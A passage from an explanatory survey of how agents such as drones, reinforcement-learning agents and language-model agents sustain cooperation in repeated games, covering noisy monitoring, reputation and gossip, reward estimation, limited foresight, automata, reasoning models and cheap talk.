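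A generous version of tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection with some probability g. Alternation then ends as soon as one drone forgives, even without another error. Forgiveness also makes cheating more attractive. Over many rounds, a partner that always defects earns an average of 1 + 4g per round, and one that defects every other round earns (5 + 3g)/2, compared with 3 for a partner that always cooperates.

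| Probability of forgiving a defection | Two such drones, with 1% errors | Partner that always defects | Partner that defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 2.25 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/10 | 2.91 | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2.98 | 3 | 3.25 |

The last two columns leave out errors. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the loss. If the drone forgives more than one in three, its partner does better by defecting every other round than by cooperating. The generous drone also earns less against a partner that always defects, getting 1 − g a round instead of 1.

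### Punishment set off by bad luck

Firms in a cartel agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each could profit by secretly selling more. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel that has to enforce its own agreement. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand happens to be weak. The firms keep to the agreement as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price drops below it, they compete for several periods and then return to the agreement.

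If the threshold and the length of the price war are right, no firm gains by cheating. Every price war then follows a fall in demand, and all the firms know that nobody cheated. They still have to fight the price war, because a firm that expected the others to overlook a low price would start to cheat. Someone watching the prices would see cooperation collapse and recover, and could easily suspect that a firm had cheated when none had.

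Drones can use the same scheme. Suppose a base station announces after each round how much of the field the two drones mapped, and a figure below a set level counts as an alarm. Because wind can also lower the figure, alarms occur in 10% of rounds when both drones cooperate and in 60% when one defects. After an alarm, both drones defect for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. With δ = 0.9, four rounds of punishment are the fewest that deter defection. The drones then cooperate for ten rounds on average before each punishment. Their average discounted payoff is 2.53 a round, compared with 2.05 if the first alarm ended cooperation for good.

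The loss has a simple lower limit. Let f be the chance of an alarm when both drones cooperate, a the chance when one defects, and L what a punishment costs each drone. Defecting raises the chance of punishment by a − f, so deterrence requires (a − f)L to be at least T − R. Drones that cooperate still lose fL a round to false alarms. At best, they therefore average

R − (T − R) · f / (a − f),

which is 2.6 in this example. The weight δ does not appear, so more patient drones cannot do better than this as long as each punishment hits both of them equally.

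A more selective alarm does help. If it sounds in only 2% of cooperative rounds and 30% of rounds with a defection, it misses more cheating, so the punishment has to last six rounds. But the drones average 2.84, because they punish each other by mistake much less often. In a 1992 passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), the economist David Pearce says that reacting to a wider range of signals with milder punishments generally loses efficiency, because the wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well.

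### When each agent has its own signal

Without the base station, each drone must rely on its own camera. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) attributes the difficulty of such games to the players' lack of common information. Two drones may disagree about whether anyone defected, and neither knows what the other saw.

Suppose misreadings are very rare and independent, and both drones cooperate until they see a defection, then defect forever. Both cooperate in the first round, but drone 1's camera registers a defection. Drone 1 knows that drone 2 follows the rule, so it can conclude that the camera was wrong. It also knows that drone 2 almost certainly saw it cooperate and will cooperate again. If drone 1 starts the punishment, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14 at δ = 0.9. If it ignores the reading, it gets about 3 in every round,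 which is worth about 30.

Drone 1 made the same comparison when it decided not to defect. So whenever the threat of permanent punishment is strong enough to deter defection, a drone that sees a supposed defection is better off not carrying out the threat. But if neither drone would carry it out, each gains by defecting. A shared alarm avoids this problem because drone 1 knows that drone 2 has heard it too and is about to defect, so defecting is also best for drone 1.

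Agents may still fail to coordinate even when their signals almost always agree. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, by Mailath and Morris, studies games in which players have nearly the same information about the past. When each drone's best move depends on the other's, a small chance that the other missed something can matter a great deal, as in the electronic mail game.

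One solution is for each drone to randomise between cooperating and defecting, with probabilities that make its partner always earn the same from either choice, whatever either drone has seen. Neither then needs to guess what the other has seen. The weakness is that neither has a positive reason to choose exactly those probabilities.

### What the folk theorems guarantee

Folk theorems describe which payoffs agents can sustain in repeated play. In the basic version, agents that see all past moves and put enough weight on the future can sustain any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each agent gets more than the others could hold it down to. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each drone must average more than 1. Both drones could average 3, or one could average 4 and the other 1.5.

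In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a similar theorem for shared noisy signals. It requires signals that help to distinguish one player's defection from another's. The base station's alarm does not, because it sounds equally often whichever drone defects. If the signal helped identify which drone had defected, that drone could be punished by having to cooperate for a while as its partner defected. Each such round yields 5 in total, only 1 less than mutual cooperation, whereas mutual defection yields 2. The punishment would mostly move payoff from one drone to the other instead of destroying it.

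Kandori reported in 2001 that cooperation was possible in some classes of games with private signals. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication* (Sugaya, 2012) proves a broader result for players who can exchange costless, unverifiable messages. If the players are patient enough, they can sustain payoffs above those of an equilibrium of the single-round game. The signals must meet a condition called individual full rank, which means roughly that a player's different actions produce statistically different observations for the others.

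These theorems establish that good equilibria exist, but they do not rule out bad ones. Two drones that always defect are in equilibrium however patient they are and however well they see each other. The theorems also allow δ to be as close to 1 as necessary, so they may not apply to drones that expect only twenty more flights. Even when a good equilibrium exists, a learning agent may not find it, and an on-board computer may not be able to calculate it.

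### Reputation and gossip

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice have little reason to fear that partner's retaliation, but they can still cooperate if others find out how they behaved. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) analyses a game in which a donor can give up c to provide a randomly chosen recipient with a larger benefit, b. No pair meets twice, and the game has no known end. If only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse. If everyone sees it, the agents can sustain cooperation when the discount factor δ is at least c/b. The same condition is enough if only the recipient sees the donor's action but reports it truthfully to the whole group.

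Zhu and colleagues tested this with agents built on eight language models, all told to maximise their own long-run payoff. Without gossip, agents built on six of the models never helped. With gossip, the share of helpful decisions ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Judging from the scores, each agent seems to have made only four decisions as a donor per run, so it is unclear how long this cooperation would last.

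The agents could cope with some false gossip. The researchers added two agents that always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the other agents compared these reports with their own experience and so still earned more than the pair. Gossip also needs a shared meaning. Cooperation fell sharply when the researchers replaced the messages with a single bit without telling the agents what 0 and 1 meant.

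Reports help less when agents judge the same behaviour from different observations. The "leading eight" rules for assigning reputations can sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same assessments. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that these rules can become unstable when agents' private observations differ.

A test by Ren and colleagues suggests that agents can gain a lot from remembering their own encounters. They had 20 GPT-4o mini agents play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Some agents started out prosocial and others self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, gave it a score from −1 to 1 and decided whether to stay in contact. It could also share its opinion with other agents. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over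 five runs.

| System | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% |
| Reputation only | 90% |
| Gossip only | 46% |
| Neither | 9% |

Adding gossip to reputation raised cooperation by only 3 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. A possible reason is that the agents rarely passed on bad news. In a second scenario, where they decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, about 90% of the gossip was positive, and praise for cooperators does little to help others learn about a defection.

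The results do not show that monitoring alone caused the cooperation. Agents with reputations could also avoid partners with low scores, and in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators formed clusters that isolated defectors. The instruction to assess themselves and others may also have prompted the agents to behave better, in which case some of the cooperation came from a change in their aims rather than fear of detection.

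### Inferring others' payoffs from one's own

An agent may see every move and still not know what rewards the other agents receive. In October 2026, two papers proposed the same basic remedy, in which learning agents use their own rewards as a guide to everyone else's.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) train each agent to predict its own reward from what it observes, what it does and what happens next. The agent then applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. A running total of these estimates feeds into a social preference. A benevolent agent values higher payoffs for others, while an inequity-averse agent dislikes being ahead or behind. The method therefore gives agents a partly shared reward without requiring any of them to reveal their own rewards.

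The agents played three games. In Escape Room, three of the five agents must pull a lever at the same time and lose 1 each so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each, which makes the best possible group total 17. The second game is Clean Up, with five agents. The third is Commons Harvest, with seven agents, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, and agents can fire penalising beams at each other. The baseline is PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no social preference. The table shows the group's total payoff, with the poorest agent's payoff in brackets, averaged over eight training runs.

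| Preference and source of others' rewards | Escape Room | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 (5) | 211 (28) |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 (0) | 657 (1) |
| Benevolent, estimates | 15.7 | 1,286 (83) | 416 (9) |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 17.0 | 964 (96) | −1,935 (−771) |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 17.0 | 1,353 (252) | 271 (0) |

In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates of other agents' rewards than with the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that past rewards alone make a cleaner look much worse off than an agent that is eating, although the cleaner can soon expect apples too. Only the agents with estimates had a feature that corrects for this by adding what the other agent can expect to earn later, so the comparison does not show that the estimates themselves are better.

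Estimated rewards worked least well in Commons Harvest. The reward model relied on image features that the agents had learned for choosing actions, not for recognising rewards, and the large penalty for being hit by a beam dominated what it learned. Benevolent agents that used true rewards earned a higher total, but one agent took about 560 of the 657 points.

A narrower view caused a different kind of failure. When each agent saw only a window of 15 by 15 squares, the inequity-averse agents with estimates earned nothing in Clean Up, even though their estimates still matched the true rewards almost perfectly. The failure came from the look-ahead feature, which estimated another agent's prospects from a part of the map that the observer had not learned to value, and so produced false gaps between agents. Adding the same feature to agents with true rewards also cut their total from 573 to zero.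 Benevolent agents with estimates, which did not use the feature, still earned about 1,280.

Agents that know what others have earned can still fail to coordinate on who makes the next sacrifice. In Escape Room, the same three agents always took the loss from pulling the lever. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated past returns and made gains count less for an agent that had been ahead. The agents began to share the burden, but the group's total return fell to between 69% and 80% of the optimum across the configurations tested. With five agents, each pulled the lever at the first step about 35% of the time, apparently independently, so exactly three pulled it in only 18% of episodes. Giving the agents a shared record of true returns did not help, because they still had no way to agree whose turn it was.

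All this assumes that the same events are worth as much to one agent as to another. The researchers also made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, a difference the others could not infer from their own rewards. Agents that estimated others' rewards still divided the returns more evenly than agents that were given the true rewards. But even agents that knew the true values did not account for the difference, so the test cannot show how much harm a wrong guess about others' values would do. The test also leaves out agents that want entirely different things, such as a drone whose owner rewards it for battery life and not for coverage.

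Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a similar idea for two players who see the full state and each other's actions. Each agent learns a function Q(s, x, y), its expected future reward in state s when it does x and its partner does y. It also learns to predict the partner's response ŷ to each of its own actions. To choose cooperatively, it adds the value that it would expect in the partner's position:

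Qᶜ(s, x, y) = Q(s, x, y) + αQ(s, ŷ, x).

The weight α sets how much the partner's position counts. In a single round of the paper's prisoner's dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0, α = 1 and a correct prediction, the agent scores each move by adding the partner's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting 4 + 0 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating scores 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting 1 + 1 = 2. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases, which works well with a copy of itself but leaves it open to exploitation. In the repeated game, a purely cooperative agent earned 0.7 a round while a partner trained with PPO earned 3.7.

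Morri and colleagues therefore added a second policy that subtracts the partner's value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how far the partner's moves fall short of what it would expect from a cooperative one. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again. This resembles the cartel's price wars, except that the agent reacts to moves it has seen rather than to a price that can fall through bad luck.

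| Total payoff of both players | Two PPO agents | Switching agent with PPO agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The switching agent learned both of its policies while playing. The method also worked between two copies of the agent with unequal payoffs, as long as both had the same actions and ranked the outcomes the same way.

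Punishment was less useful in a small two-player version of Clean Up, where it is less obvious what counts as defection. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14, a PPO agent and the switching agent earned 16, and a PPO agent and the purely cooperative agent earned 18. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The switching agent tried to disable its partner far more often than two cooperative agents did when playing each other, but a disabled partner cannot clean.

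## How limits on memory, foresight and reasoning matter

The threat of punishment deters an agent only if the agent looks far enough ahead to take the punishment into account. Suppose a drone plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 against another drone that cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects forever. If the first drone considers only the current round, it defects, because defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. From the next round on, both drones get 1 a round.

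A drone with a look-ahead of one compares plans for two rounds:

| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, then defect | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Cooperate twice | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Defect twice | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The drone's best plan is to cooperate now and defect in the next round. But it makes a new plan every round, and each one starts with cooperation. It therefore never defects unless it learns that it has reached the last round.

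The size of the temptation makes no difference here, because the drone collects the 5 once under either plan and only chooses when. Waiting a round gains it R − P. If it gives the next round's payoff a weight of δ, it cooperates when R + δT is at least T + δP, which means

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, δ must be at least 0.5. A drone with unlimited look-ahead faces the same condition, so looking more than one round ahead gives no advantage against this partner.

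Looking one round ahead is enough only because the punishment starts immediately. If it started three rounds after the defection, the drone would need to look three rounds ahead. A partner that catches fewer than half of all defections would not deter a drone that looks one round ahead either.

The drone must also believe that its partner will respond to what it does now. Suppose both drones look one round ahead and each predicts the other's choices with the same reasoning it uses for its own. Each then treats the next round as the last and expects the other to defect then, whatever happens now, so neither has a reason to cooperate. With the same short look-ahead, drones that reason more deeply about each other do worse.

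### Short-sighted harvesting

Managing a shared resource can require more foresight, because the resource takes time to run down. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example with n harvesters and a stock scaled to 4n units when full. From a full stock, each harvester either shows restraint and takes 2 units, or takes 4. The remaining stock, s, regrows to s + 2s(1 − s/4n). If all show restraint, each gets 2 units in every round. If all take 4, each gets 4 units once and nothing afterwards.

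A single harvester with the whole stock to itself has nobody to conflict with, so if it ruins the stock, the loss is due entirely to short foresight. This happens when it doesn't look ahead at all, because it takes all 4 units immediately. If it looks one step ahead, it compares taking 2 units now and 4 next (2 + 4) with taking 4 now and none next (4 + 0). It therefore takes only 2, and it keeps postponing the larger harvest each time it repeats the comparison.

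With four harvesters, foresight alone does not protect the stock, because their interests conflict. If one grabs while the others hold back, 6 of the 16 units remain and regrow to 13.5. If it then returns to restraint, it gains 2 extra units from the grab and loses about 0.7 over all later rounds, so even a harvester that counts every future round comes out ahead. The other three also lose about 0.7 each, so the group ends up about 0.8 worse off.

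Foresight starts to matter again if the others respond. Suppose they answer any grab by grabbing in every round from then on:

- With a look-ahead of one, a harvester expects 4 + 3.4 = 7.4 from grabbing now and again in the next round. Restraining itself now and grabbing in the next round brings only 2 + 4 = 6, so it grabs.
- With a look-ahead of two, it sees that grabbing now leaves nothing for the third round, so the total stays at 7.4. Waiting one round brings 2 + 4 + 3.4 = 9.4, so it restrains itself.

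The stock cushions the punishment for a round, and the harvester has to look past that round to be deterred.

### When the best plan is out of reach

More computing power would let an agent look further ahead, but some planning problems grow too fast for this to help much. In the earlier example of two nodes sharing a radio channel, the number of complete plans per node grew from 128 for three stages to over two billion for five. A planner has to search for the best pair of plans, because what one node should do after a series of observations depends on what the other will do after every series it might have seen. There are 16,384 pairs for three stages, about a billion for four and more than four billion billion for five.

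Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finding the best joint plan, even for two agents with a shared reward, is as hard as any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can take exponentially long just to write down. No algorithm can solve all such planning problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size. This is true even when the two agents' observations together identify the true state.

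The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which rules determine which tiles may lie side by side on a huge floor. A referee privately gives each agent the address of one square, and each agent names a tile for its square. The team fails if the squares are neighbours and the tiles may not lie side by side, or if both agents have the same square but name different tiles. Since neither agent knows the other's square, they can be sure of success only if they have already agreed on a legal pattern for the whole floor. Forty yes-or-no observations are enough to give an address on a floor with a trillion squares, so the agents may need an enormous plan beforehand even though they receive very little information during the task.

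This result applies to the worst case. Many real tasks have structure that a planner can use, and a team can settle for a good plan instead of the best one. But anything the team loses by settling is lost even though its members' interests don't conflict.

When agents have separate rewards, they may be unable to find even an equilibrium. Folk theorems for repeated games construct one by picking an outcome that is good for everyone and threatening to punish whoever departs from it. With three or more players, the others must work out together how to hold a defector's payoff down, and that calculation can be intractable. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues showed in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2008) that finding any equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three players, even approximately, is as hard as finding one in a single-round game with two. Nobody has an efficient algorithm for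 that problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Two-player repeated games do not have this difficulty.

Their theorem covers games in general, but in many particular games an equilibrium is easy to find. For example, three drones that never lead a formation are in equilibrium without calculating anything. Limits on the players can also make the hard cases easier. Halpern, Pass and Seeman later showed that an approximate equilibrium can be found efficiently if the players can only do efficient computations and have access to encryption, because the punishers can then coordinate in messages that the defector cannot decode.

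### Agents too simple to count the rounds

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the partner's move determines the next state. "Always defect" needs one state. Permanent punishment needs two, because the machine cooperates in one until its partner defects, then moves to the other and defects forever.

If two drones know they will play exactly 100 rounds and can count them, backward induction leads them to defect from the start, and each gets 100 points. Two automata that punish defection cooperate throughout and get 300 each. A drone could get 302 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, but an automaton needs 100 states to do that. With fewer, it must return to an earlier state while both are still cooperating, so it repeats the same loop and never reaches the defection. Defecting in round 99 only breaks even,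 since 5 + 1 equals 3 + 3, and defecting earlier loses points.

Abraham Neyman proved more generally in 1985 that cooperation in every round of a prisoner's dilemma like this one is an equilibrium if each automaton has at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In 1994, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended the result to much larger automata. Cooperation remains possible until the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and beyond that only defection is left. The players can sustain cooperation by making each other follow a complicated sequence of moves, which uses up the states they would need to count rounds.

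Any drone's on-board computer has far more memory than these limits allow. Counting to 100 takes seven bits, and an automaton with 2¹⁰⁰ states needs only a hundred. The argument applies better to an agent that has plenty of memory but no clock, such as one whose learned policy does not take the round number as an input.

A preference for simplicity can also destroy cooperation. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), Rubinstein considered players who repeat the prisoner's dilemma forever and, when two automata earn the same payoff, choose the one with fewer states. If two automata that punish defection always cooperate with each other, neither uses its punishing state. Either player can therefore switch to a one-state automaton that always cooperates, and the other player then gains by always defecting.

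A threat survives only if it is part of normal play. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a three-state automaton can include one by defecting for two rounds, then cooperating, and starting over whenever its partner departs from the same pattern. Two such automata earn a little less at first but average 3 a round in the long run. A partner that always defects gets 1, 1 and 5 in turn, an average of about 2.3. One opening defection would be too few, because that partner would then get 1 and 5 in turn, which also averages 3, and would need only one state.

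### Thinking one step further in the traveler's dilemma

In the traveler's dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994, two players each claim any amount from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Morri and colleagues used a smaller range of claims but otherwise kept the same rules.

A player who expects the other to claim 100 does best by claiming 99, which earns 101. A player who expects 99 should claim 98, and so on. After 98 steps the claims reach 2, which is the only equilibrium. Two players who both reason k steps get 100 − k each, which is 100 with no steps, 90 with ten and 2 with 98. If one reasons further than the other, it gets 4 more than its partner, so each has a motive to think one step further than the other.

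If the players could choose only between c and c − 1, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma with T = c + 1, R = c, P = c − 1 and S = c − 3. In the full game, no single claim is best against every claim the other player might make, so a player's best claim depends on how far it expects the other to reason. Both players therefore do much better than in equilibrium if one commits to a high claim and lets the other see it. If one player openly claims 100, the other claims 99, and they get 97 and 101 respectively. Together they receive 198 of a possible 200, compared with 4 in equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, seeing the partner's committed move does not change a player's best move.

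In the traveler's dilemma with a bonus and penalty of 2, a player with no idea what the other will claim has little reason to claim far below the maximum. If the other player is equally likely to make any claim from 2 to 100, the best claims are 96 and 97. Going lower helps only if the other player's claim is almost the same, and otherwise tends to reduce the player's payoff. With a bonus and penalty of 40, the best claims under the same assumption are 20 and 21. People follow a similar pattern. Capra, Goeree and colleagues reported in 1999 that claims stayed near the top of the range when the bonus was small and fell close to the equilibrium when it was large.

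### Language-model agents with longer memories

Longer memory hurt language-model agents in many of the games they played in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), even though an agent that sees 80 past rounds can still base its move on the last two. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. Their instructions were to maximise their long-run total and to write out their reasoning before each move.

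The study covered seven open-weight models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a traveler's dilemma with claims from 2 to 5, and a trust game in which defecting on a cooperator earns 20 instead of 10. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The table gives some cooperation rates, averaged over three runs. In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest claim counts as cooperation.

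| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26% | 89% | 35% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

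Agents with no memory cannot reciprocate, and they mostly defected. Seeing two past rounds was often enough for agents to cooperate at a high rate. Liu and colleagues say that longer memories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. That count is generous, since it includes Mistral-7B in the trust game, where cooperation barely changed. But in 15 of the 18, cooperation fell by more than 20 percentage points when agents could see 80 rounds instead of two.

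Their explanation is that a stray defection leads to retaliation, and both then stay visible in the record for a long time. To test this, they kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so prompt length alone did not explain the drop in cooperation. The agents' behavior may still have been reasonable, because a partner's record of cooperation or defection is a good basis for deciding whether to trust it.

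With 80 visible rounds, removing the written reasoning raised cooperation in 15 of the same 18 combinations. Some gains were only a few points, but Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7% to 100%. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public good game fell from 53% to zero.

Some of the jumps in the results without written reasoning seem more likely to come from a detail of the prompt than from memory. In the traveler's dilemma, Llama-4-Scout made the highest claim 0.7% of the time with two visible rounds, 99.3% with three and never with five. In the public good game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79% of the time with three visible rounds and never with any other number.

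Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public good game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, which it had not trained on. They selected the passages for their style of reasoning, regardless of the move that followed, but 98% of the passages ended in cooperation. The model may have learned to look ahead, or simply to cooperate. Testing it against a partner that always defects would help distinguish these explanations.

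### Hundreds of agents

Willis and colleagues had language models do all their reasoning before play began. They asked three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. The programs played 20 rounds of a public good game, a threshold game or the harvesting game. A program could use the whole history of the game, but that history showed only how many players had cooperated in each round, not which ones. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies under instructions such as "selfish" and 512 under instructions such as "collective".

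The instruction made a large difference. When tested against every possible history of a short public good game, Claude's collective strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Each model's ability to reason was the same in both cases.

Even groups made up only of collective strategies sometimes did badly. In the threshold game, the group does best when exactly half of its members contribute, but the collective strategies contributed too often. In the harvesting game, groups of 64 collective strategies from Gemini achieved total welfare only about halfway between the worst possible total and the best. Nobody had told these agents to put themselves first, so the losses look like failures to plan and to divide roles.

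The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on the size of the groups that played together:

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective share, groups of 4 | Collective share, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
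| Threshold | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Both group sizes drew on the same strategies, so limited reasoning cannot explain the difference by itself. The incentives changed. A contribution of 1 to the public good returns 0.5 to the contributor in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the harvesting game, a single grab from a full stock costs the grabber about 0.7 in later rounds in a group of four, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. One agent's move also barely changes the count that 63 others see, so it is less likely to make them respond. (The simulation leaves out everything except payoffs that might affect which assistant people choose.)

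### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. If cooperating in a single-round public goods game is a mistake from the agent's own point of view, agents that reason better should cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this in groups of four, where contributions double and the group shares them equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

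| Developer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 99 | 93 |

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents. The prompt described future interactions only as uncertain, so the o1 agents had little reason to expect that cooperation would benefit them later.

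Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o split the decision into steps. Using 15 steps lowered its contribution rate from 96% to 33%. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", so extra steps can add a goal as well as a calculation.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents could contribute up to 20 tokens and choose whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish each other. On average, four models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens, while the reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. The prompt described the rules but gave the agents no goal, so each model had to supply its own.

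Comparing models in this way cannot separate the effect of reasoning from other differences in their training, so a cleaner comparison varies how long one model thinks. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini at three reasoning-effort settings, and its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 and then 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, but the results don't support the idea that more thinking always makes an agent more selfish.

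The effect also varies between studies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models. Thinking modes raised strategic depth scores in all three pairs of models tested, but their effect on cooperation varied. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of what Li and Shirado had found. The two studies used different sets of games and different prompts.

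Reasoning can also raise cooperation when cooperating is in the agent's own interest. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) includes a harmony game, in which each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. Reasoning models from the Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 families cooperated every time, while models without reasoning did not. In the study's main game, the reasoning models tended to respond more strongly to how their partner played.

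These results fit the view that reasoning helps a model act on a goal, and that the goal comes from its prompt and training. On this view, more reasoning will make a model that pursues its own payoff defect more in a single-round dilemma and cooperate more in a harmony game. But a model can also reason correctly and ignore the answer, as when Huynh and colleagues' agents identified the better plan and still gave their usual share. To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experiment would have to state the goal, keep the model and its partners fixed, and vary only how long the model thinks. It would also have to measure the agent's own payoff, because a fall in cooperation may reflect either a new mistake or the correction of an earlier one.

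## What better sensing, communication and rewards each repair

More reasoning helps an agent pursue the reward it already has, but it cannot provide missing information or change the reward. Better sensors can provide that information and, in repeated play, reveal when a partner defects, but they don't change the reward either.

Agents can fill many of the same gaps with less equipment by exchanging messages. A drone can ask its neighbour what lies behind a hill instead of carrying a longer-range camera, but the neighbour may gain from sending a false answer.

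### What talk can and cannot do

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, such a message can be enough to get both hunters to choose stag. If hunter 1 says "stag" and hunter 2 believes it, hunter 2 does best by going for the stag, which brings 4 instead of 3. Hunter 1 expects this, so it does best by keeping its word. The message moves both hunters' expectations from one equilibrium to the other without changing any payoff.

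In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting remains the dominant strategy however much the agents talk. Each agent can work this out about the other, so neither has reason to believe a promise to cooperate. Talk starts to matter when later payoffs depend on it, as when agents use gossip to warn a defector's future partners.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that cheap talk may lack credibility even when both players would prefer to coordinate. A hunter who plans to catch hares earns 3 if its partner hunts the stag and 1 otherwise, so it too would say "stag", and its partner cannot infer the plan from the message. One reply is that a hunter who expects to be believed has no reason to plan on hares, since hunting the stag would then earn 4. The objection still holds if the hunter doubts that its partner will believe it.

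An agent's reward also affects whether it reports facts truthfully. Suppose one area is worth 10 and another 4, and only drone 1 knows which is which. Drones that choose the same area split its value, so a truthful report brings both to the better area and earns them 5 each. If drone 1 lied and drone 2 believed it, drone 2 would go to the poorer area and drone 1 would get the full 10. Drone 2 can foresee this, so it ignores the report and picks an area at random.

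With a marginal-contribution reward, drone 1 has no reason to lie, because drone 1 gains when drone 2 knows which area to leave to it. When nobody can change the rewards, drone 2 can still compare reports with what it finds on arrival and stop trusting a partner that has misled it. This threat deters lying only if the two drones expect to meet again.

### Agents that share a goal but not a view

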